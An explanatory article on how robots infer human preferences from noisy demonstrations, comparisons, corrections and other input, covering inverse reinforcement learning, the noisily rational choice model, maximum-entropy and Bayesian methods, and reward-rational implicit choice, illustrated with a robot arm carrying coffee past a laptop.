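# Inferring what people want from noisy and imperfect input in robot learning

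## Why a robot has to infer what a person wants

In robot learning, machines acquire behaviour from data instead of from rules that an engineer writes. Much of the data comes from people, who guide a robot's arm through a task, choose between two of its attempts, push it away from something fragile, or tell it what it got wrong. Such input rarely states in full what the person wants, and some of it is mistaken, so the robot has to infer what people want from what they do and say. Researchers now call this reward learning, preference learning or inverse reinforcement learning, depending on the kind of input. Control engineers were already working on a version of the problem in 1964, before it had any of these names.

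Carrying coffee across a table with an open laptop on it is harder for a robot arm than it looks. A person might take hold of the arm and guide it across, keeping the cup upright and well away from the laptop. Two recent papers, *Robots That Know What to Ask* by Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), open with versions of this task.

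### Copying the movement

A state is the condition of the scene at one moment, including the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the cup and laptop. An action is what the arm does next, such as a small movement to the left. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A demonstration is a trajectory that a person produces to show how the task should go.

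The most direct way to use a demonstration is to copy it. Imitation learning does this by fitting a policy, a rule that maps each state to an action, to the states and actions in the person's demonstrations. It does not represent why the person swung wide around the laptop. If someone then moves the laptop half a metre, a robot that merely replays the movement will still steer around the laptop's old position, and may carry the coffee over the keyboard.

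Large modern systems still fail in this way. A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Several such models succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) kept the scenes but moved the objects or slightly altered the tasks, and performance nearly collapsed. On one group of tasks with changed positions, OpenVLA and Pi0 never succeeded, and Pi0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. *RageVLA* (2026) concludes that the models "have learned to replay trajectories". The same paper presents a policy that takes the positions of objects as an explicit input, and its performance falls far more slowly than Pi0.5's as the objects move. A learned policy can therefore take account of where objects are, but one that tracks the laptop has learned, at most, how people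 moved around laptops. It doesn't represent how much a detour is worth, which the arm needs to know when a crowded table forces it to pass close to either the laptop or somebody's elbow.

### Scoring the movement

A reward function fills that gap. It is a rule that scores trajectories, and it stands for what the person wants. Most of the work on the coffee task and its relatives builds the score out of features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour: the length of the path, the tilt of the cup, the time the cup spends above the laptop. Each feature φ gets a weight w, and the reward of a trajectory τ is the weighted sum

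R(τ) = w·φ(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + w₂φ₂(τ) + … + wₖφₖ(τ)

where φ(τ) adds up each feature over the whole trajectory. A negative weight marks something to avoid. The ratio of two weights is a rate of exchange, for instance how much extra travel the person would accept to keep the cup off the laptop for one more second.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that writing a reward as a weighted sum of features is less restrictive than it seems, because with a separate feature for every pair of state and action, the sum can express any reward. In practice, engineers keep the list of features short, and the robot cannot learn to account for anything missing from it.

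The argument for learning a reward instead of a policy is that the reward carries over to new situations. Abbeel and Ng call the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", though they present this as a founding presupposition of their field and do not try to prove it. In their example of motorway driving, the traffic is different every time, so replaying an expert's path would be useless, but a preference for keeping a distance from other cars would still apply.

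Economists infer preferences for a similar reason. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of Denmark's tax on new cars. The tax has long been so high and steady that past records hold little evidence of what a lower tax would do, but a model of what car buyers prefer can still produce a prediction. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16–24%.

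### Planning in reverse

A robot that has a reward function can plan by searching for the trajectory with the highest score. Reward inference does the reverse, starting with a trajectory and looking for a reward function that would have made it a good choice. When the input consists of demonstrations, this is usually called inverse reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a reward that somebody has already specified.

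The control theorist Rudolf Kalman studied the reverse problem in 1964 for a narrow class of systems, linear ones with a single control variable and a quadratic measure of performance. He asked which measures of performance a given control law optimizes. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) applied the question to people who steer machines by hand, asking what criterion an operator is optimizing if their performance is optimal.

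They were partly motivated by a complaint that engineers still make: nobody can compute the best behaviour before defining "best", and in practice designers were trying one definition after another until the result looked good. They also recognised a problem with inferring the criterion from the behaviour. If any criterion is allowed, every control system, even an unstable one, is optimal for some criterion. Their own calculations on models of human operators were inconclusive.

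Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, brought the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour into machine learning. They found that a large set of reward functions fits any observed behaviour, which they called degeneracy. To choose among them, they used a heuristic that prefers a reward function under which the observed behaviour outperforms its alternatives by as much as possible.

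Abbeel and Ng found a way to learn from an expert despite degeneracy. Their algorithm guesses reward weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the expert's lead is small. The robot can then match the expert's average feature totals, μ, to within a small distance ε. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the difference in reward between expert and robot is w·(μ_expert − μ_robot), which cannot exceed ε for any weights of length at most 1. The robot therefore does nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, without having identified that reward.

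In a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, the method performed nearly as well as the expert after a few demonstrations. A simple imitation policy, which repeated the expert's action in cells it had seen demonstrated and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations. The comparison slightly favors reward inference, because its planner already knew how the grid responds to each action and the imitation policy could not use that knowledge.

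### One demonstration, many rewards

The guarantee covers performance in the setting of the demonstrations, but not the weights, which the robot reuses when the table changes.

Suppose the laptop stands in a corner and the person moves the cup straight across the table, a path of 8 decimetres, when a detour would have been 11. A hurried person might have a weight of −1 on each decimetre of travel and 0 on each second above the laptop. A careful person might have the same weight on travel but −5 on each second above the laptop. Then somebody moves the laptop to the middle of the table, where the straight path would hold the cup above it for two seconds.

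| Laptop | Weights | Straight path | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner | Hurried (−1, 0) | −8 | −11 |
| In the corner | Careful (−1, −5) | −8 | −11 |
| In the middle | Hurried (−1, 0) | −8 | −11 |
| In the middle | Careful (−1, −5) | −18 | −11 |

When the laptop is in the corner, the scores are identical, so the robot cannot tell from the demonstration which person gave it. The hurried person still goes straight when the laptop is in the middle, but the careful one goes around it. Rawat and Rust point out that, more generally, reward functions can predict the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another.

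A better-chosen layout can rule out more weightings, but many still remain. If the person goes round a laptop in the middle of the table, the robot can drop the hurried weighting. But the detour adds three decimetres and saves two seconds above the keyboard, so any penalty greater than 1.5 per second would have led to the same choice. The robot therefore has a lower bound on how much the person minds, but no upper bound. Multiplying every weight by ten would also leave the choice unchanged. Even a reward of zero for everything fits the choice, because all paths then tie. As *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, no single experiment can rule out a constant reward.

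Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment provides a real example. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the learned controllers reproduced all five. One style was to stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars. The inferred weights were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right. Nothing in the style favours left over right, and the driver never entered either lane, so the difference between those two weights is very unlikely to reflect anything the driver wanted. The difference did no harm while the car stayed in the middle lane, but if that lane were closed, the weights would favour the left lane over the right, a preference the driver never expressed.

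### Keeping several answers open

When many reward functions fit, a cautious robot keeps them all in play and gives each a probability. Bayes' rule is the recipe for revising those probabilities. In words: the robot's belief in a set of weights after seeing the input is proportional to its belief beforehand, multiplied by how probable that input would be if those weights were the right ones. As a formula,

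P(w | D) ∝ P(D | w) × P(w)

where D is the input, P(w) is the prior, P(D | w) is the likelihood and P(w | D) is the posterior. The sign ∝ means that the robot rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The robot starts by assuming the person is equally likely to be hurried or careful. When a laptop is in the corner, both kinds of person are equally likely to take the straight path past it, so seeing that path leaves the odds even. Suppose the laptop is now in the middle, where a careful person goes around it nine times in ten and a hurried person one time in ten. After one detour, the probability that the person is careful is 0.9. After a second, it is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

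The result depends on those two invented rates. They make up the human model, which is the assumption about what a person with given wants would do. The usual choice is a noisily rational model, in which the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with how good it is. The calculation also treats the two detours as independent evidence. If the same false belief caused both, the second adds nothing, and the robot ends up more confident than the evidence justifies.

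### How input and wants come apart

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert is trying to maximise a reward, "without necessarily succeeding". People fall short in several ways, and a fix for one may not help with another.

The simplest kind of error is a slip in execution. A person means to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop, but their hand jerks and the cup passes over the keyboard. A robot that treats every movement as deliberate will infer that the person is happy for coffee to be carried there. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a similar example, in which a demonstrated path strays onto grass. A learner that assumes the expert is perfect has to lower its penalty for crossing grass, which distorts its choice of other routes too. The robot's model of the person therefore has to allow for some error. More demonstrations then help, because jerks in random directions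 tend to cancel out.

Errors with a lasting cause do not average out over repeated demonstrations. Someone who does not know that a cup's lid is loose will move the cup briskly every time, and ten demonstrations will only strengthen the robot's conclusion that the person does not mind spills. Dragan, in *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, lists further causes: people may not know how a machine will respond, may still be learning, or may be unable to plan far enough ahead. A robot can correct for these limits only if its model of the person includes them. In the loose-lid example, it has to infer both what the person believed about the cup and what they wanted.

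Limited attention is harder to handle. In Merker and colleagues' example, the person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and the distance to the laptop varies between demonstrations. The robot later keeps the cup upright but passes uncomfortably close to the laptop. Their model of the demonstrator multiplies each feature's importance by the attention the person paid to it, so an important feature that got no attention has the same effect on the demonstrations as an unimportant one. The robot can't tell the two apart from more demonstrations of the same kind, so it has to ask about the laptop or otherwise draw the person's attention to it.

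Words and gestures can leave out part of what a person wants even when the person makes no mistake. Someone who says "Bring me coffee" hasn't told the robot to keep the coffee away from a laptop. Someone who says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" names one object but wouldn't want coffee on the phone beside it either. Repeating the sentence would not help, because the robot needs background knowledge about why people say such things. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing* uses a language model to supply this knowledge and widen "laptop" to electronics in general. "There is some higher-level intention behind the words that you say," Nathan Dennler, one of the researchers, told Chu (2026), in *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands*. The language model can also generalize too broadly, and a robot that avoids everything with a battery may find no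 path across the table.

The robot cannot observe why a person guided it in a particular way. If they move it low over a laptop's keyboard, their hand may have jerked, they may have been distracted, or they may not mind risking the laptop because they plan to throw it away.

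## Modelling the person as someone who chooses well but not perfectly

One jerk of the hand is enough to mislead a robot that assumes its teacher never makes mistakes. Suppose the arm can carry the coffee along three routes: near the laptop, through the middle of the table, or wide around the edge. The routes score 0, 1 and 2 for a person who cares about the laptop, and 2, 1 and 0 for a person who cares only about speed. If both demonstrate perfectly, the first always takes the wide route and the second always takes the near one.

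Suppose someone who cares about the laptop takes the wide route nine times and the near route once by mistake. A perfect demonstrator who cared about the laptop would never take the near route, so that one mistake reduces the probability of "the laptop matters" to zero, and no number of wide routes can raise it again. The nine wide routes also reduce the probability of "only speed matters" to zero. Applying Bayes' rule would then mean dividing zero by zero. A reward function that ranked the two routes as equally good would fit all ten demonstrations, but it would be wrong about this person.

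Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found related problems in two earlier methods. Maximum margin planning looks for weights under which the demonstrated behaviour clearly beats every alternative. Often no such weights exist, because the person made mistakes or because the robot's planner leaves out something the person was reacting to. Abbeel and Ng's method of matching the expert's feature totals still works with an imperfect expert, but the robot may have to switch at random between several policies to match them. Many such mixtures match equally well, and the method provides no way to choose among them.

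### Giving every option a chance

The noisily rational model gives every option some probability and gives better options more:

P(τ | w) = exp(β R(τ)) / Z(w)

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The denominator Z(w) sums exp(β R(τ′)) over the choice set, which contains every trajectory τ′ that the person could have chosen. Dividing by Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

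The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows towards infinity the probability of choosing anything but the best option falls to zero. Each extra point of reward multiplies an option's odds against any other by exp(β). Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that only the product of β and the scale of the reward can be inferred from choices, since doubling every weight and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Many papers therefore drop β and use the size of the weights to represent how reliably the person chooses. How to set β is a separate question, and the examples here use β = 1.

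The exponentials of 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 2.718 and 7.389, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by this total gives the three routes' probabilities.

| Route | Score if the laptop matters | Probability | Score if only speed matters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0 | 0.090 | 2 | 0.665 |
| Middle | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.245 |
| Wide | 2 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.090 |

If the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that the laptop matters and the person takes the wide route, that probability rises to 0.665/(0.665 + 0.090), or 0.88. The middle route would have left it at 0.5, because the person is equally likely to take that route whether or not the laptop matters.

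This model also lets the robot cope with the slip. Each wide route multiplies the odds in favour of "the laptop matters" by 7.4, and the near route divides them by the same amount. After nine wide routes and one near one, the odds are still about nine million to one. As with repeated detours, that figure is far too high if the demonstrations share a cause, such as a habit of swinging the arm wide.

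### Why an exponential

Plenty of other formulas would also favour better options. The exponential has roots in psychology, economics and information theory.

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that every option has a positive desirability, and that people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the total. The odds between two options then don't depend on which other options are available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pitis shows that if those odds depend only on the difference in reward, they must be an exponential function of it. Here ψ(d) is the odds between two options that differ by d points. Wide beats middle by one point and middle beats near by one point, so the odds of wide against near are ψ(1) × ψ(1). Wide beats near by two points, so the odds are also ψ(2). The only increasing function that satisfies ψ(a) × ψ(b) = ψ(a + b) for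 all differences is an exponential. The argument needs at least three options, because with only two, the odds could be any increasing function of the difference. Pitis also proposes the exponential rule as a standard for how artificial agents should choose, whereas Luce was trying to describe people.

Economists reached the same formula by assuming that people make no mistakes. In the models that Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, and that Rust later extended to sequences of decisions, a person always takes the best option, but each option's value includes a random shock that the observer cannot see. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, the choices look random to the observer and follow the exponential formula exactly. Rawat and Rust show that machine-learning researchers got the same probabilities by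 giving the decision maker a bonus for behaving unpredictably, but doubt that people value unpredictability.

The robot therefore cannot use the formula to identify the cause of the noise. If someone who usually goes wide takes the near route, their hand may have slipped, or they may have noticed that the far edge of the table was wet. The robot should learn from the choice if the person was avoiding the wet edge, but it should not copy a slip.

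The third derivation starts from ignorance. Suppose the robot knows only that the person's choices reach a certain average reward, somewhat below the best possible. Many probability distributions have that average. The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes set out in 1957, recommends the most evenly spread of them, the one with the largest entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ). To find it, attach a multiplier β to the condition on the average and a multiplier λ to the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero:

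−log P(τ) − 1 + β R(τ) + λ = 0

Solving for P(τ) shows that it is proportional to exp(β R(τ)). A higher average reward requires a larger β. In the three-route example, β = 1 gives an average score of 1.58, compared with 1 for random choice and 2 for perfect choice.

This derivation identifies the distribution that adds the fewest assumptions to a known average. It gives no evidence that people err this way, and a person with a consistent bias could reach the same average with a very different pattern of choices. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) lists a dozen papers that adopted the exponential model from different starting points. That agreement made the model the field's default, but only observations of people can show whether it describes them.

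### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Ziebart and colleagues turned the third derivation into an algorithm. Their condition is that the modelled person's average feature totals must match those in the demonstrations. Among all the distributions over paths that meet it, they take the one with the largest entropy, which is again exponential in the reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, still presents the method as one of the main approaches. It works like this:

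1. Add up each feature along every demonstration, and average the totals.
2. Guess a set of weights.
3. Work backwards from the end of the task. For every state, add up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from there. The share of that sum that begins with a particular action is the probability that the modelled person takes the action.
4. Work forwards from the start with those probabilities, to find how often the modelled person visits each state.
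5. Use the visits to compute the modelled person's average feature totals, and subtract them from the demonstrated ones.
6. Change each weight in proportion to its difference, return to step 3, and stop when the differences vanish.

The differences in step 5 are the gradient of the log-likelihood, so following them moves the weights towards those that make the demonstrations most probable. If the outcome of every action is certain, the log-likelihood has no local maximum lower than the global one where the procedure could get stuck. With the backward and forward passes, the robot doesn't have to list every path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the task.

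An example with one feature shows how the loop works. The feature is distance from the laptop, scored 0 for the near route, 1 for the middle and 2 for the wide one. Of ten demonstrations, seven take the wide route, two the middle and one the near, so the average score is 1.6. With a weight of 0, the modelled person picks at random and averages 1. This is 0.6 below the demonstrated average, so the algorithm raises the weight. At a weight of 1 the modelled average is 1.58, and at about 1.06 it reaches 1.6 and the algorithm stops.

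Because the totals match, Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee still holds. The maximum-entropy condition also selects one way of behaving from the many that match the totals.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using twelve weeks of GPS data covering more than 100,000 miles. The map had over 300,000 road segments, with features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. For trips not used in training, the algorithm was given only the start and end, and its most likely route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route. The figure was 75.3% for maximum margin planning and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The improvement is modest, and part of it may come from the map's features, which capture much of what matters to a driver, whereas a robot in a kitchen seldom has such a complete list.

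### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

The algorithm above returns one set of weights, even when others would fit the data almost as well. A year earlier, *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) had described a way to keep the whole posterior.

One approach models each action separately. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward the person can collect after taking action a in state s and acting perfectly from then on, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The probability of the action is proportional to exp(α Q*(s, a)), where α has the same role as β. Multiplying these probabilities over all the observed actions gives the likelihood of the demonstrations.

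Engineers can use the prior to include their background knowledge. If most states probably have negligible reward, a prior that peaks at zero makes sense. If the task is to reach a goal, a better prior makes rewards likely to be low in almost all states and high in a few. Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm is a special case of this approach. It finds the single most probable reward function when the expert is perfect, the robot knows the expert's whole policy, and the prior has a sharp peak at zero.

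No formula gives the posterior directly, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it with an algorithm they call PolicyWalk:

1. Start from a random reward function, which assigns a number to each state, and plan the best policy for it.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function, one small step away.
3. Check whether the current policy is still the best one. If it isn't, update it with a few rounds of planning, which is much cheaper than planning from scratch.
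4. Compare the two reward functions by likelihood times prior. Move to the new one if it does better. If it does worse, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two values.
5. Repeat from step 2 many times, and keep the reward functions visited along the way.

The robot spends more of its walk among probable reward functions, so the ones it collects approximate the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir recommend using the posterior's average, because the posterior usually has several peaks and the highest may hold little of the total probability. They also prove that the best policy for the average reward loses the least reward on average over the posterior. With probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 for the two reward functions in the coffee example, the average scores are 1.76 for wide, 1 for middle and 0.24 for near, so the robot goes wide.

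They tested the method on random problems with between 10 and 1,000 states. Some of the simulated experts had stopped learning before they reached the best policy, and others planned only a limited number of steps ahead. In both cases the Bayesian estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less reward. Ng and Russell's algorithm assumes a perfect expert, so the test mainly shows that allowing for errors helps when the expert makes them.

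PolicyWalk is slow because of the repeated planning in step 3. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a sampler with much simpler computations at each step. The sampler scales better than PolicyWalk and also works when states vary continuously, as the joint angles of a robot arm do.

### One choice or many small ones

Ziebart and colleagues treat a demonstration as one choice among whole paths, and Ramachandran and Amir treat it as a series of choices among actions. The two approaches can give the same routes different probabilities. Suppose one route passes the laptop on the left, the way on the right later splits into two routes, and all three routes are equally good. A person who chooses among whole paths takes each route a third of the time. A person who first chooses a side, and sees the two sides as equally good, takes the left route half the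 time and each of the others a quarter of the time. If this second person travels the same routes in reverse, the forks come in a different order and the probabilities can change.

Ziebart and colleagues object that under the per-action model, the best policy may not be the most probable one. The practical difference was small in their taxi data. Routes predicted by a per-action model shared 77.3% of the distance with the drivers' routes, compared with 78.8% for their own model.

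The disagreement disappears, at least when actions have deterministic outcomes, if the per-action model replaces the value of the best continuation with the "soft" value, (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q), which sums over all the continuations. With β = 1 and every route worth 0, the left side is worth 0 and the right side log 2, or 0.69. The person now goes right two times in three and takes each of the three routes equally often. Rust had derived the same soft value from hidden shocks in the 1980s, as the average value of a choice to somebody who will see the shocks before choosing.

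When outcomes are uncertain, the per-action form is safer. Suppose the arm can carry the cup across for a sure score of 2.5, or slide it across and score 4 half the time and 0 the other half. Sliding is worse on average, with a mean score of 2. Ziebart and colleagues' approximation for uncertain outcomes weights an action by the average of its exponentiated rewards, which is 27.8 for sliding and 12.2 for carrying. It predicts that a person will slide the cup 70% of the time, because the lucky outcome dominates the average. A model that averages the scores before exponentiating predicts 38%. A robot that used the first model could mistake ordinary caution for a strong dislike of sliding. Ghosal and colleagues accordingly model demonstrations as sequences of actions with soft values, noting that nobody can select a whole trajectory in advance when outcomes depend partly on chance.

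### The sum that nobody can compute

The normalising sum Z(w) is the hardest part of the calculation, but the grid example doesn't show this because it has only three routes. A robot arm with seven joints, each of which can move up, move down or stay still, has 2,187 possible actions at every step, and more than 10⁶⁶ possible trajectories over twenty steps. Real joints move continuously, so the sum becomes an integral. The robot also needs a new value of Z for every set of weights it considers. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, call the problem "doubly intractable" because the robot must account for every trajectory and every reward function.

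The normalising sum Z measures each score against what else the person could have achieved. Without it, a robot can draw the wrong conclusion, as Hoegerman and Losey show with an example in which a robot must learn whether to hold a cup horizontally or vertically. A horizontal cup scores −5 under their "horizontal" reward function, which is the best possible score under that function, and −1.57 under their "vertical" one, which is the worst possible. If the person holds the cup horizontally and the robot compares only the raw scores, it concludes that the person wants the cup vertical, because −1.57 is higher than −5.

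In the three-route example, the normalising sum Z is 11.107 under both reward functions, so it cancels and the robot could have ignored it. Such cases are rare. Hoegerman and Losey show that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the weight vector has length 1, Z is constant only if the possible feature totals form a sphere centred on zero. Some published methods still leave the normalising term out. Ramachandran and Amir treat theirs, a sum over actions, as a constant in their proof that PolicyWalk converges quickly, although that sum changes with the reward function.

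One approximation draws trajectories at random and averages their exponentiated rewards. It approaches the right answer as the number of samples grows, but a small sample is likely to miss the best trajectories, which matter most when β is high. Another keeps only the best trajectory's term. In the three-route example, that term makes up 67% of the sum at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5, so this approximation is more accurate for a reliable person than for an erratic one. Ziebart and colleagues reduced the set of alternatives instead, comparing each taxi driver's route only with other reasonably good routes.

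Hoegerman and Losey instead use a method from statistics that avoids computing Z. Whenever the robot considers new weights, it simulates a trajectory that a person with those weights might produce. It then compares how well the old and new weights account for the real and simulated trajectories together. This comparison is a ratio in which each normalising sum appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the sums cancel. The simulation is approximate, and in one test the method took 20% longer than the alternatives.

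In simulations of pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee, this method had the lowest error in the inferred weights, and ignoring the sum had the highest. The simulated people followed the noisily rational model exactly, which real people may not do. Ten volunteers then corrected a real robot arm to bring it closer to a behaviour the experimenters had shown them. The method again had lower error than sampling, using the maximum or ignoring the sum, at least when it took into account that each correction builds on the last.

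With large neural networks, researchers usually train a policy instead of computing the sum. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) describes the usual method as two nested loops. The inner loop trains a policy that does well under the current reward while staying as random as possible, and the outer loop adjusts the reward to widen the gap between the demonstrations and that policy. The policy's behaviour stands in for the alternatives in Z. This method takes a lot of computation, and its training is unstable.

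### When some options are nearly the same

Even an exact sum can mislead the robot, because its value depends on how the robot counts the options. Adding a second wide route to the example, a centimetre from the first and with the same scores, raises the sum from 11.107 to 18.496 if the laptop matters. The chance that the person goes wide then rises from 0.67 to 0.80, although nothing about the person has changed. After seeing a wide route, the robot now gives "the laptop matters" a probability of 0.83 instead of 0.88. Going wide is weaker evidence than before because the extra route raises the chance of going wide by a larger factor if only speed matters than if the laptop matters.

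The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's rule in 1960, and the best-known version now involves buses. A commuter indifferent between a car and a red bus should not become more likely to travel by bus because the company paints half its buses blue. In a modern case from Pitis, a language model chooses among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The exponential rule gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91%. Economists' standard remedy, the nested logit model, sorts the options into groups and treats the person as if they first chose a group and then an option within it.

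Trajectories don't come in groups, though. Between any two routes across a table there is another, and the crowding is uneven, because open space has room for many variants while a narrow gap between laptop and wall has room for few. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, replace the groups with a continuous measure of similarity:

P(τ | w) ∝ exp(β R(τ)) / Σ s(τ, τ′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all trajectories τ′, and s is largest when two trajectories have the same features and falls as their features become less similar. A trajectory therefore counts for less when many others have similar features. With two identical wide routes, each counts for half as much, and the chance of going wide returns to 0.67. The designer can choose how quickly s falls, but Bobu and colleagues set this automatically from the spread of the sampled trajectories.

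An online study tested whether people behave this way by showing participants a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group had one good route past it on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% went left. A second group had two more equally good routes on the right. The standard model predicted that only 23% of this group would go left, while LESS predicted that the share would stay at 47.5%. The actual share was 41%, which differs significantly from the standard model's prediction but not from LESS's. However, the second group had only 37 people, too few to show that LESS is accurate. Participants also tended to prefer one of the three routes on the right, which neither model predicted.

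Bobu and colleagues found in simulations that a robot inferred the reward better when it assumed the model that had generated the demonstrations, whether that was LESS or the standard model. With demonstrations from LESS, assuming LESS still worked better when the robot lacked two features that the simulated people used to judge similarity. The researchers take that second result "with a grain of salt", because a hidden feature that made every route look distinct would bring people's choices closer to what the standard model predicts.

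Their last experiment used the coffee task itself. Twelve people guided a seven-jointed arm that held a mug, keeping it close to the table, away from a laptop or away from their own bodies. Nobody knew the true reward functions, so Bobu and colleagues instead measured how consistent the robot's conclusions were when it compared the same demonstration with different random samples of alternative trajectories. In the laptop task, LESS was more consistent with samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, and the difference disappeared at 300 and above.

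But when the robot pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the standard model was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to how the model handles crowding. It treats a demonstration in a sparse region as strong evidence, because there are few similar alternatives, and gives little weight to one in a crowded region. Among twelve demonstrations, a few are likely to fall in sparse regions, and those few determine the result whichever alternatives the robot samples. If they come from people who strayed close to the laptop, the robot will be consistently wrong.

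## Reading demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and other input

Someone who sees the arm heading for the laptop will probably push the arm aside, shout at it or hit the stop button rather than record a new demonstration. The noisily rational model assigns probabilities to trajectories, so to learn from a shout, the robot needs some way to relate it to trajectories.

### One formula for many kinds of input

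Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every input as a choice, even when the person doesn't think of it as one. Whoever builds the robot has to specify two things. The choice set C contains the options the person could have picked. The grounding function ψ maps each option to the robot trajectory it stands for, or to a spread of trajectories if the option is vague. The likelihood of option c is then

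P(c | w) = exp(β R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β R(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C, and R(ψ(c)) is an average if c stands for several trajectories. Bayes' rule turns the likelihood into a posterior as before. Jeon and colleagues fitted nine kinds of input from earlier research into this formula, sometimes by slightly changing the original method. These are the main ones:

| Input | Choice set | What each option stands for |
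|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced | That trajectory |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | That trajectory |
| Push | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned trajectory, bent by the push |
| Stop button | Pressing it or leaving it alone | Standing still from now on, or finishing the plan |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any trajectory that complies with it |
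| Praise or scolding | Praise or scolding | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |
| Hand-written reward | Every reward function the engineer might have written | What the robot does with it in the test settings |

In the three-route example, a demonstration of the wide route raised the probability that the laptop matters from 0.5 to 0.88. For a comparison, the sum has only two terms:

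P(τ₁ | w) = exp(β R(τ₁)) / [exp(β R(τ₁)) + exp(β R(τ₂))]

If the robot offers the wide and near routes and the person picks the wide one, the probability again rises to 0.88. If it offers the wide and middle routes, the same answer gives only 0.73, because those two differ by just one point. A comparison also provides no information about what the two trajectories have in common. If both deliver the coffee, the answer is no evidence that delivery matters, whereas a demonstration of delivery is evidence because the person could have put the cup down halfway. Comparisons have the advantage that the robot knows exactly what the options were, while with a demonstration it has to guess.

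A press of the stop button seems to carry very little information, but the formula extracts some:

P(stop | w) = exp(β R(τ_stop)) / [exp(β R(τ_stop)) + exp(β R(τ_plan))]

Suppose the arm is on the near route, which scores 0 if the laptop matters and 2 if only speed does. Standing still with the coffee scores 0 either way. Someone who cares about the laptop presses the button half the time, and someone who cares only about speed presses it 12% of the time. After one press, the probability that the laptop matters therefore rises to 0.81.

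Even a reward function that an engineer writes by hand can serve as evidence of what the engineer wants, instead of as an order. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this in 2017 under the name inverse reward design. Engineers check a draft reward by watching what the robot does with it in a few test settings, so the draft is reliable there and perhaps nowhere else. If w̃ stands for the weights the engineer wrote and w for the ones they really want, then

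P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of what the robot does with w̃ in the test settings)

Suppose the engineer charges 1 point per decimetre of travel, forgets about laptops, and tests the arm at the table from the first example, where the laptop is in the corner. The arm goes straight across, which suits the careful and the hurried person equally, so the missing laptop term is no evidence that laptops don't matter. If the robot started with even odds between the careful person's penalty of 5 points per second and the hurried person's penalty of 0, the odds stay even and the average penalty is 2.5. When the laptop moves to the middle of the table, the straight path scores −13 and the detour −11, so the robot goes round, whereas a robot that took the written reward literally would carry the coffee over the laptop.

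The choice set helps a robot interpret instructions sensibly. An arm that never moves complies with "Don't carry it over the laptop", but someone who wanted the arm to stay still would have said so. Because the choice set includes that other instruction, the robot can infer that the person didn't want it to stay still. The robot should also interpret praise and scolding relative to what people expected of it, since an arm that usually spills may earn praise for a cup that is only slightly tilted. Jeon and colleagues extend the scheme to the state of a room. If a carpet beside a paved path is spotless, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too.

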